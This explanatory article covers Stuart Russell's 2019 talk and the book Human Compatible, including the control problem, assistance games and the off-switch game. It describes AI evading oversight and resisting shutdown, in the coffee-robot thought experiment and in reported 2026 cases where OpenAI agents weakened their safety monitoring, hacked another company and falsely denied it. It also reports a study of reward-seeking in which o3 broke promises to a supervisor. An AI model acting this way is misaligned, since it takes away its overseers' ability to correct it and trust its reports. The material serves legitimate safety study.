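# Stuart Russell's 2019 Google talk on Human Compatible and provably beneficial AI

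## The talk, the speaker and the book

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). In late 2019 he gave a talk to Google staff about his new book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and took their questions. In the book, Russell argues that AI researchers have been wrong to build machines that pursue a fixed goal as well as possible, because this becomes dangerous once a machine is more capable than the people who set its goal. He proposes machines whose only purpose is to serve what people want, and which start out unsure what that is.

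### The talk

The talk was part of Talks at Google, a speaker series that Google employees started in 2006. In *Talks at Google*, an article on the company's blog, Leoni (2017) counted more than 4,000 events up to that June, with about 12 more every week. Staff volunteers host them in offices around the world, and anyone at Google may attend, so Russell was speaking to a general company audience rather than a research seminar. Most guests have nothing to do with AI, and Leoni's list of favorites includes Toni Morrison, Noam Chomsky and Tina Fey. The invitation was not an endorsement, as Google attaches a notice to the series' podcast that the speakers' opinions are their own.

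Google says all the talks end up on YouTube, but searches have turned up no video, transcript or announcement of this one, so its exact date, office, host, length and running order are unconfirmed. The closest substitutes are slides Russell used in January 2019 and September 2020, and interviews he gave between October 2019 and February 2020. They show what he was arguing in those months, but not his exact words at Google.

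Russell argued this often. In November 2018 he gave a guest lecture in California. The abstract, in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2018), described a survey of coming developments in AI, some of them "enormously positive". On 16 December 2019 he answered readers' questions on Reddit. More than 700 people attended his Turing Lecture in 2020, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances* (2020), a news page from his research center at Berkeley. He answered many of their questions in writing.

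Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), give some idea of how he liked to build the case. He started from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans, because they will take in more information and look further ahead. He then described the upside before turning to the downside. He put the "net present value" of human-level AI, meaning the value today of all the future income from it, at about $13,500 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that equals an extra $675 trillion a year forever, or roughly eight times the world's economic output in 2019.

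The later set opens with Alan Turing's prediction that thinking machines would at some stage take control, but it also gets to the benefits early. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell compared a trip to Australia in 1800, which cost a billion dollars, took ten years and probably killed the traveler, with the same trip in 2020, which cost $1,000 and took a day. He then asked his audience to imagine the same fall in cost for everything else, from building hospitals to training surgeons, which would give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. Google's staff probably heard something similar, though this is a guess. The benefits matter to the argument either way, because Russell wants people to build a different kind of AI rather than stop building it.

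### The speaker

Russell, an Englishman born in 1962, studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty. His best-known work is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. *Stuart Russell*, a speaker biography from the European AI conference ECAI 2020, lists the book as available in 14 languages and used at more than 1,400 universities in 128 countries. Many of the engineers who work on AI, at Google and elsewhere, presumably learned the subject from it.

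Norvig was head of Google's core search algorithms and later a director of research there. In a presentation summarized on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, he said that the hard part of AI is deciding what to optimize, not the algorithms. Russell starts from a similar observation but draws a more alarming conclusion.

For decades, Russell's own research aimed to make AI work better. In January 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave him its Feigenbaum Prize. The citation, which appears in CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences*, honors his methods for representing knowledge and reasoning with probabilities, and their use in the global seismic monitoring that checks compliance with the nuclear test ban treaty. It mentions no work on the dangers of AI. The monitoring system has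 to infer from faint, noisy signals at scattered stations what happened underground and whether any of it was a bomb. *Human Compatible* proposes that machines infer what people want in a similar way.

In a 2019 interview on the *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell described how he came to worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the interview on the day the book came out. The first edition of the textbook, in the mid-1990s, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", because everyone was trying to match or beat human intelligence and nobody seemed to be asking what would happen if they did. He called that section "a little equivocal" because it said people might lose control or might get a golden age. By the third edition, in 2010, writers mostly outside the field, such as Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had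 made the fear of losing control better known, and the textbook gave it more room.

Around 2013, he said, it struck him that the field had been thinking about AI in entirely the wrong way. A year later he and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in an editorial that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley with Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and several other researchers. By his account, the book came out of "the first couple of years of thinking" about a solution. It is an early report from a research program and does not present a finished design.

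### The book

Viking published *Human Compatible* in the United States on 8 October 2019, and a British edition was on sale the same day. Russell wrote it for a general audience, but he also hoped to convince AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions", quoted in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review by a researcher who had spent two summers at CHAI. He told the Future of Life Institute that specialists should accept that the first phase of their field is over. He also said the public should stop thinking of AI as a "magic juice that triples the value of your startup company" and learn something about how it works.

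The book has ten chapters. The first three trace the idea of intelligence in humans and machines, the next three cover the problems intelligent machines bring, and the last four set out Russell's alternative.

Russell argues that AI will keep improving because there is so much money in improving it. Nobody knows when machines will outdo people across the board or how long it would take to make such machines safe, and he sees this as a reason to start early. Nearly all AI follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. But he argues that people cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong somewhere. With a weak machine this is only a nuisance, because someone can reset it, correct the objective and try again. With a machine more capable than its makers, Russell says, a wrong objective sets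 up a kind of chess match between the machine and humanity, which humanity would lose. He proposes instead a machine that follows three principles. It aims only to satisfy human preferences, does not know at first what they are, and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, since it might be about to do something they would hate. Russell hopes to prove mathematically that people are better off with such machines than without them.

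He calls machines that pass this test "provably beneficial". The phrase was the title of his January 2019 slides, and the publisher's description in CHAI's *Stuart Russell’s New Book Now Available on Amazon for Pre-Order* (2019) promised machines both "provably deferential and provably beneficial". A proof guarantees benefit only when its assumptions hold, and here the assumptions are about how people behave and how a machine reasons. Much of the dispute over the book is about whether those assumptions are close enough to the truth.

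Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes how Russell starts with debates already in the news, such as Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars. He traces the trouble in each to a system that optimizes one easily described quantity instead of the full range of things people value, then argues that a superintelligent system would have the same fault on a larger scale. This order is persuasive, but the argument depends heavily on the last step, because a recommendation algorithm that harms its users is evidence that people specify objectives badly, not yet that they could lose control for good.

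The book also covers harm that people do on purpose. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) lists autonomous weapons and the mass manipulation of opinion among the book's subjects. Russell's new foundation for AI does little about either, since a machine that faithfully serves a malicious owner is still dangerous. The final lecture of a spring 2021 AI course at UC Berkeley presented the same program as "possible and desirable" but described the problems of misuse and overuse as "completely unsolved".

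The talk and the book came out when AI was good at a few things. It could beat the best human players at Go and recognize pictures of dogs, but anything intelligent "in the human sense" still seemed some way off, according to *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a spring 2020 episode of the Preposterous Universe podcast. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that AI was "mostly not very good". In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he said the attempt to combine learning from data with knowledge and reasoning was just beginning. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

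### Objectives, utilities, expected values and preferences

Most of Russell's argument depends on four terms, which one of his own examples can explain. In it, a passenger gets into a self-driving car and says "take me to the airport".

An **objective** is what a machine is built to achieve. Control theorists write it as a cost to minimize, and operations researchers write it as a sum of rewards to maximize. Suppose the car's makers have chosen the shortest average travel time as its objective. The highway takes 40 minutes on seven days out of ten and 90 minutes on the other three, when there is a jam. The back road always takes 65 minutes.

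To compare them, the car needs the **expected value** of each route's travel time, an average weighted by probability. It multiplies each possible time by its probability and adds the results. This gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55 minutes for the highway and 65 for the back road, so the car takes the highway.

But check-in closes in 70 minutes, and the passenger cares about the flight more than about the drive. A **utility** is a number that says how much a person prefers an outcome. Let her give 100 to arriving early, with time for breakfast, 80 to arriving just in time and 0 to missing the plane. The size of the scale is arbitrary, as it is with Fahrenheit and Celsius, but the spacing means something. An 80 for "just in time" says that she would be equally happy with that result for certain or with a gamble that gave her an 80 percent chance of arriving early and a 20 percent chance of missing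 the plane. (Whether real people have anything so tidy in their heads is another matter.)

The same weighted average now gives an expected utility. It is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 for the highway and 80 for the back road, so she would choose the back road. But the car, working perfectly, takes the highway, and she misses her flight three times in ten.

The makers can easily fix that mistake by changing the objective to the best chance of arriving within 70 minutes, and the car will then take the back road. But if the hospital calls halfway there to say that her child has been hit by a car and is in the emergency room, the car will still follow its improved objective and take her to the airport.

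The objective keeps missing the person's **preferences**, which Russell defines as their ranking of whole possible futures, including the flight, the child, the bank balance and the state of the world long after the trip. By this definition, the phone call does not change the passenger's preferences. If her child were hurt, she would always have ranked a future in which she rushes to the hospital above one in which she catches her plane. She only learns from the call which futures are still possible. "Take me to the airport" was only what Russell calls "a little local manifestation" of that larger ranking. A human driver would understand this without being told and turn the car around. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that in a car built with current algorithms, the airport becomes "the sole life purpose of the vehicle".

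## The standard model and the problem of control

The self-driving car in the airport example follows the standard model. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives Russell's fullest account of the model. He starts with an agent, which is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. People define the agent's objectives "and the machine does the rest". The objective is fixed, because nothing that happens while the machine is running can change it. It is also known, because the machine treats it as the complete truth about what it should do.

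The details depend on the kind of problem. A route planner gets a cost for each stretch of road and a test for whether it has arrived, and it looks for the cheapest sequence of moves that passes the test. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designers supply a reward function R, which gives a number for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The system then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

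R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The algorithm does not check whether R is the right formula, and it runs the same way whether R counts clicks, paper clips or cured patients.

Many fields outside AI work like this. In a New York Times article that October, Russell (2019) gave the examples of autopilots that keep a plane as close as possible to level flight, statistical methods that minimize prediction errors, retailers that pick store sites for shareholder returns and governments that set policy for GDP growth. On a conference slide, Russell (2017) listed AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory as fields that take utility to be "exogenously specified", meaning that the objective comes from outside the method. An engineer can prove that an autopilot is optimal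 for a given objective, but the proof doesn't show that the passengers would have chosen that objective.

Russell includes these fields because he thinks the fault is an assumption that AI shares with older disciplines, rather than a flaw in one technique. In his view, better techniques leave that assumption in place and make it more dangerous.

AI took its idea of intelligence from a theory about people. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends, and by the 1940s mathematicians and economists had turned this into the rule that a rational person maximizes expected utility. Russell's January 2019 slides accordingly call humans *intelligent* to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and the field defined machine intelligence the same way. This definition does little harm when applied to people, because their objectives are already their own.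 But Russell called machines *beneficial* to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives, and a machine can meet the first definition yet fail the second, as the airport car does when it takes the highway.

### The argument in four premises

Turing made his prediction that machines would take control in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. Russell turns it into a question, the control problem: how can people keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than they are? By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. He does not assume that machines will become conscious or invent objectives of their own. His argument needs only these premises:

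1. AI systems will eventually make better real-world decisions than people.
2. People cannot write down everything they value, so the objective they give a machine will leave something out.
3. The better a machine is at optimizing a wrong objective, the worse the outcome for people.
4. Almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Russell defended these arguments twice in October 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum based on a chapter of the book, he answered a series of objections. He also argued on Facebook with Yann LeCun, the company's director of AI research, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had just published an opinion piece called "Don't Fear the Terminator". Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun a pioneer of deep learning, tried to summarize both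 sides during the exchange. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

### Machines that decide better than people

Some critics denied that machines would ever surpass humans. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell replied that the report gave no evidence for this, and asked what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

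Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only because people let them. Russell partly agrees with Kelly, and wrote in 2022 that no single scale fits AI and that there will be no single moment when it overtakes human intelligence. His argument requires only that machines be better than people at the abilities that determine who gets their way.

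The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about control of superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The asteroid example makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because nobody can calculate when superhuman AI will arrive the way astronomers can calculate an orbit, but not knowing the date is hardly a reason to wait.

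LeCun objected that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could come up with new strategies for its objective in the real world. That was fair in 2019, but it is out of date. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had carried out a self-directed hack into another company, Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

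Russell did not foresee how this would happen. In 2022 he still thought it "overly optimistic" to expect general-purpose AI from more data or computing power, and he expected the field to move back from deep learning toward systems built on logic and probability, which it has not done so far.

### Objectives that leave things out

In *The Future of AI*, Russell calls the difficulty of specifying a correct objective the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

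The omission can be small and technical. Engineers often train photo-labeling software to make as few errors as possible, which treats all errors as equally bad. Mistaking a person for a gorilla then counts the same as mistaking one breed of dog for another. Google's photo software labeled pictures of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend as gorillas. Presumably nobody at the company thought the two kinds of error were equally bad, but nobody had included the difference in the software's objective.

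The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well, but if they are not part of its objective, they are "none of its concern". He compared the machine to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis establishes that such a machine is possible, but not whether the training methods people use would produce one.

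In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. He was writing about a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", a condition that Russell included in his 2017 slides but cut from the 2019 version. If people can interfere, they can correct the objective, and much of the argument with LeCun was about whether they will always be able to.

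### Clicks

A weak machine with a wrong objective mostly does what its makers intended, because it cannot find anything else to do. The airport car, whose objective was the shortest travel time, could only choose between two roads, so it did not matter that its makers had forgotten about ambulances. A far more capable car with the same objective might turn every traffic light on its route green and hold up an ambulance.

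Russell's favorite real example is social media, where the objective is to maximize clickthrough, the share of displayed items that users click. He argues that an algorithm can do this by learning what people want, as one would expect, but also by changing people so that they become more predictable.

Suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of varied posts and 20 percent of angry political ones, but after a week of seeing only angry political posts, she clicks on 60 percent of them. At 100 posts a week, varied posts bring 120 clicks in four weeks. Angry political posts bring 20 in the first week and 60 in each of the next three, for a total of 200. A system that maximizes this week's clicks will show her the varied posts. A system that maximizes the month's clicks will show her the angry political posts and change her tastes, even though nobody made changing users part of its objective.

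So a lot depends on how the system works. A recommender that only predicts the next click has no incentive to change anyone, though it might do so by accident. A reinforcement learner that counts later clicks does have one, and in the debate Russell advised against using such learners, with fixed objectives, in systems that deal with people. (A machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences might also find it easier to change them, which is a difficulty for his own proposal.)

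The hypothesis that optimizing for clicks reshaped users has a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it is weaker than Russell's slides suggest. LeCun wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthrough several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. This is decent support for the claim that clicks were the wrong objective, but it does not show that the algorithm changed users' preferences or made them easier to predict. Russell gives no measurements of either effect in his slides, in the debate or in the Spectrum article, though in the article he writes of "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". A proper test would follow similar users with and without the recommender and check whether their tastes changed and whether their clicks became easier to predict. A feed full of angry posts is weak evidence of such a change,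 since the user may have liked angry posts all along.

### The coffee robot

According to Russell, AI researchers most often respond that we can always switch the machine off. He thinks a superintelligent machine would have thought of that already. He gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal.

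In the debate he described this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model made up of situations, actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. The optimal robot therefore presses the button, even though nobody has given it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

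Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. The model can include this risk. If pressing the button carries a 5 percent risk that people destroy the robot before it gets the coffee, pressing is worth 0.95 and the robot leaves the human alone. But the robot behaves well only because it is weak, and it goes back to pressing the button once it can get the risk of retaliation below 1 percent.

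LeCun's answer was to put safeguards in the objective. He wrote that nobody builds cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would build a superintelligent machine without safeguards. This also works up to a point. If the robot loses 1 for harming a human, pressing the button is worth nothing. However, Zador had also mentioned that a powerful robot could survive in other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The forcefield harms nobody, so the penalty does not apply and the robot gets its full 1. Zador meant this as a reason not to worry about killer robots. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Like the original objective, the safeguard requires somebody to think of everything in advance.

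LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. That is true of errands, but objectives such as profit are never finished. He also proposed a second machine designed solely to neutralize the first. Bengio, drawing on what Russell's reply implied, pointed out that the second machine would be armed and could have a misspecified objective too.

Philosophers have since disputed a related claim, that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal does nothing irrational, because it has not failed to pursue any goal it still has. This may be right about rationality, but it is less reassuring about a robot that engineers have built to pick whichever action leads to the most expected coffee, because there will be less coffee if someone rewrites its goal.

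LeCun argued more convincingly that people can correct objectives as problems appear. Parents do this with children and lawmakers do it with companies, and engineers can do it more easily because they can modify a machine directly. He found the Facebook story unremarkable because the company took measures when bad side effects emerged. He also argued that if companies and governments share the standard model's flaw, as Russell claims, then the problem belongs to law and economics and has nothing to do with AI as such.

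Russell answered with the example of fossil fuel companies, which were designed to maximize profit, not to endanger humanity. He said they had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had out-planned everyone who tried to rein them in. He had a similar answer for the psychologist Steven Pinker, who trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with AI. Russell wrote that this culture had not prevented Chernobyl or Fukushima, and that when it does work, it is because people point out how things might fail.

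Neither example settles the debate. Facebook's objective was easy to correct because the algorithm did not resist, but the correction still came only after the system had reached billions of people. The oil companies did resist, but through human executives and lobbyists. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment whose author often agreed with Russell and Bengio, found that "confusion hangs thick in the air" on all sides. Bengio's summary was probably the most useful comment in the thread. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, and that Russell was not, given the stakes. He added that as machines become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

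### Language models

Russell's examples all have an objective that somebody wrote down. The language models behind today's chatbots and agents fit this description less clearly. Companies first train a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which human raters or automated graders score its output. Both stages of training fit the standard model, since an algorithm optimizes a formula, but the finished model need not pursue that formula. LeCun made this point in 2019, saying that AI systems optimize an objective in advance and then carry out their tasks without regard to it.

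Russell's 2021 lecture slides partly answer this by saying that the objective "need not be explicitly represented in the agent" and that the agent can be an entire distributed system, which presumably could include a company and its training process. The definition then still holds, but knowing the objective is no longer enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Researchers have seen systems behave in ways that don't match the objective in simple games. For example, one system was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

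*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning had taught a language model to try to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader would reward. Usually nobody can tell, because a good grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore wrote thousands of fake documents about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite, and trained a copy of the model on them until it had absorbed the claims. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows. The researchers used training rather than putting the claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved a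 prompt or recognized it as a test.

They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The first tests used trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set those other authorities against one another, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model had not just become more suggestible.

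The next test was of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could only finish its task by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The 87 percent was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any fake documents, so the big change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

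This is one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their method a good deal before it worked reliably. The size of the effect also varies. Redwood Research had trained two other models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models and only from 2 to 15 in the other.

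Even so, the result is close to what Russell feared. Training on a score produced a model that often follows the score even when this conflicts with its estimate of what its developers want. In some transcripts it writes out the conflict and goes ahead anyway, which Brooks thought a dangerous machine could not do. But the model learned the objective of satisfying its grader during training, without anyone giving it that objective, so even a perfectly written objective might not be enough. A model could learn to satisfy a flawless grader and still do something else when it infers that no grader is present.

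In October 2026, OpenAI also described two cases outside the laboratory in which its agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. Nothing in the account shows that the agents were protecting a goal or avoiding a shutdown, as the coffee robot would. OpenAI suggested that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

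OpenAI had encountered the problem of persistence before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. LeCun had this kind of correction in mind, and it worked because people noticed the failures. In October, the agents weakened the monitoring itself.

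## Assistance games and the off switch

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, states the three principles of his alternative to the standard model as follows:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behavior.

Russell means these principles as advice to designers, not as laws for a machine to obey. Under the first, the machine gives its own survival no value, except where people would miss its services or have to pay for repairs. The third does not tell it to imitate people. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university. A machine that observes him should conclude that he badly wants his children to have an education, and look for a way to help that harms nobody.

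### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical model of this idea. Russell, one of the paper's four authors, later renamed the model the assistance game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain a person's behavior. That method assumes the person acts as if the robot were not there. But someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

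An assistance game therefore has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

- a set of states S that the world can be in
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ and Aᴿ
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which give the chance of each next state after both players act
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that both players receive, where θ stands for the human's preferences
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each possible θ before play begins
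- a discount factor γ

Chance picks a starting state and a θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step they both observe the state, act, see what the other did and collect the same reward. The robot then updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | aᴴ) ∝ P(aᴴ | θ) × P(θ)

The term P(aᴴ | θ) is a model of how a person with preferences θ would behave. If the model is wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions from what it sees. A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximize the expected discounted reward.

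Nobody has to program either player to teach or ask questions, because teaching and asking can both raise the shared reward. Russell's usual illustration is a game about office supplies. The human, Harriet, can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, because one of each is worth only $1.00. But the robot would respond with 90 staples, for a total of $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up two cents but shows the robot that she values the two almost equally, so it makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00.

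*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result in a small cooking game. The human sometimes does best to wait, because picking up an ingredient could mislead the robot about the recipe. A cook working alone would have no reason to wait.

The robot also treats an instruction as evidence about a person's preferences. In the airport example, "take me to the airport" is evidence that the passenger values getting there more than the car would otherwise have estimated, other things being equal. When the hospital calls, other things are no longer equal, so the car has a reason to ask her where to go. In his January 2019 slides, Russell adds that a robot can be useful while knowing little about people's other preferences, as long as it leaves everything else alone. People have already arranged the world roughly to suit themselves,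 so an unexplained change is more likely to annoy than please them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same approach to the coffee robot's incentive to stay switched on. In the game, the robot is considering an action whose utility to Harriet is U. Harriet knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, or switch itself off, which has utility 0, or announce its plan and wait while Harriet decides whether to switch it off.

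If Harriet is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The three options are then worth:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so waiting is never the worse choice. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This argument is a version of a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

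In Russell's numerical example, the robot might book Harriet an expensive hotel. It considers every utility from −40 to +60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth the average, +10. If the robot waits, there is a 60 percent chance that she likes the plan, in which case the average utility is +30, and a 40 percent chance that she stops it, in which case the utility is 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so the robot gains 8 by leaving the decision to her. If interrupting her reduced utility by more than 8, it should book the room without asking.

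Real people make mistakes. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability e, however much is at stake. When she is wrong, she blocks the good bookings, for 0, and allows the bad ones, which have an average utility of −20 and come up 40 percent of the time. This gives −8, so waiting is worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

That is more than 10 only if e is below 8/26, or about 0.31, so a robot that expects her to be wrong a third of the time will book the hotel without asking.

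Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that Harriet allows an action of utility U, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows as the robot becomes less certain and as her choices follow her interests more closely. The second is the utility her interventions would lose if she made them at random. The formula doesn't always favor deferring to the human, and it shouldn't. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

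Certainty removes the robot's incentive to wait. If the robot is sure that the hotel is worth exactly +10, booking and waiting for a perfect Harriet are both worth 10. If she errs even 1 percent of the time, waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot books without waiting. Uncertainty about how good the hotel is doesn't restore the incentive if every value the robot considers possible is positive. A robot that puts the hotel's utility somewhere between +5 and +15 should book it whatever the exact value, so it has nothing to learn from her decision.

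Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value for its user, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### What "provably" covers

Russell's January 2019 slides list two theorems under a diagram of this game: the robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off, and it "is provably beneficial". Both follow from the derivation above. Harriet gets 0 without the robot and can expect at least 0 with it (18 in the hotel example).

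The proof assumes that Harriet knows what the action is worth to her and decides accordingly. It also assumes that the robot's probabilities are right, that it reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility for her, that asking her has no downside and that there is only one decision. Even then, the benefit is an average over the possibilities in the robot's prior. Russell acknowledges in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that the result holds only "under certain assumptions" about the prior.

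Russell wants a much stronger theorem. It would show that the behavior of a machine with specified components and learning algorithms is very likely to be nearly as good for people as that of any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. The theorem would have to hold however intelligent the components became. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that the field is a long way from proving this for really intelligent machines, and that "provably beneficial" is "an aspiration rather than a promise".

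Russell compares the assumption that humans are rational to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid. No such beam exists, but the calculation is useful if real beams bend only a little. He says the human case is probably much worse, because people are far from rational. Proofs can also fail because they leave something out. Some password systems are provably secure in mathematical terms, but an attacker can work out the password from the sound of the keyboard. Similarly, a program that provably cannot rewrite its own code might persuade a person to rewrite it.

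No theorem shows that any system people have built is playing an assistance game. Someone would have to establish that the system has a prior over human preferences, updates it correctly and acts on the result. Russell doubts we can say precisely that even the Go program AlphaGo has the purpose of winning, because it picks moves more or less at random once it calculates that it has lost. It is harder still to say what purpose today's language models have, since they do not necessarily pursue their training objective.

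### When the robot stops deferring

Russell himself points out that a robot that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring, because its deference comes from uncertainty. If the robot's prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences, however small, he expects the robot to become certain of them. She then has no reason to switch it off, because it always does what she would have chosen.

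But if the robot's prior rules out Harriet's true preferences, the robot can become certain of something false. Suppose a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet, but the robot considers only values between 25 and 75 cents. It will settle on 25 and stop asking. In Russell's more worrying example, a robot that helps with the climate has a long list of things people might care about, from sea level to hurricanes, but the list omits the color of the sky. The robot will turn the sky orange if that lets it control sea level slightly better.

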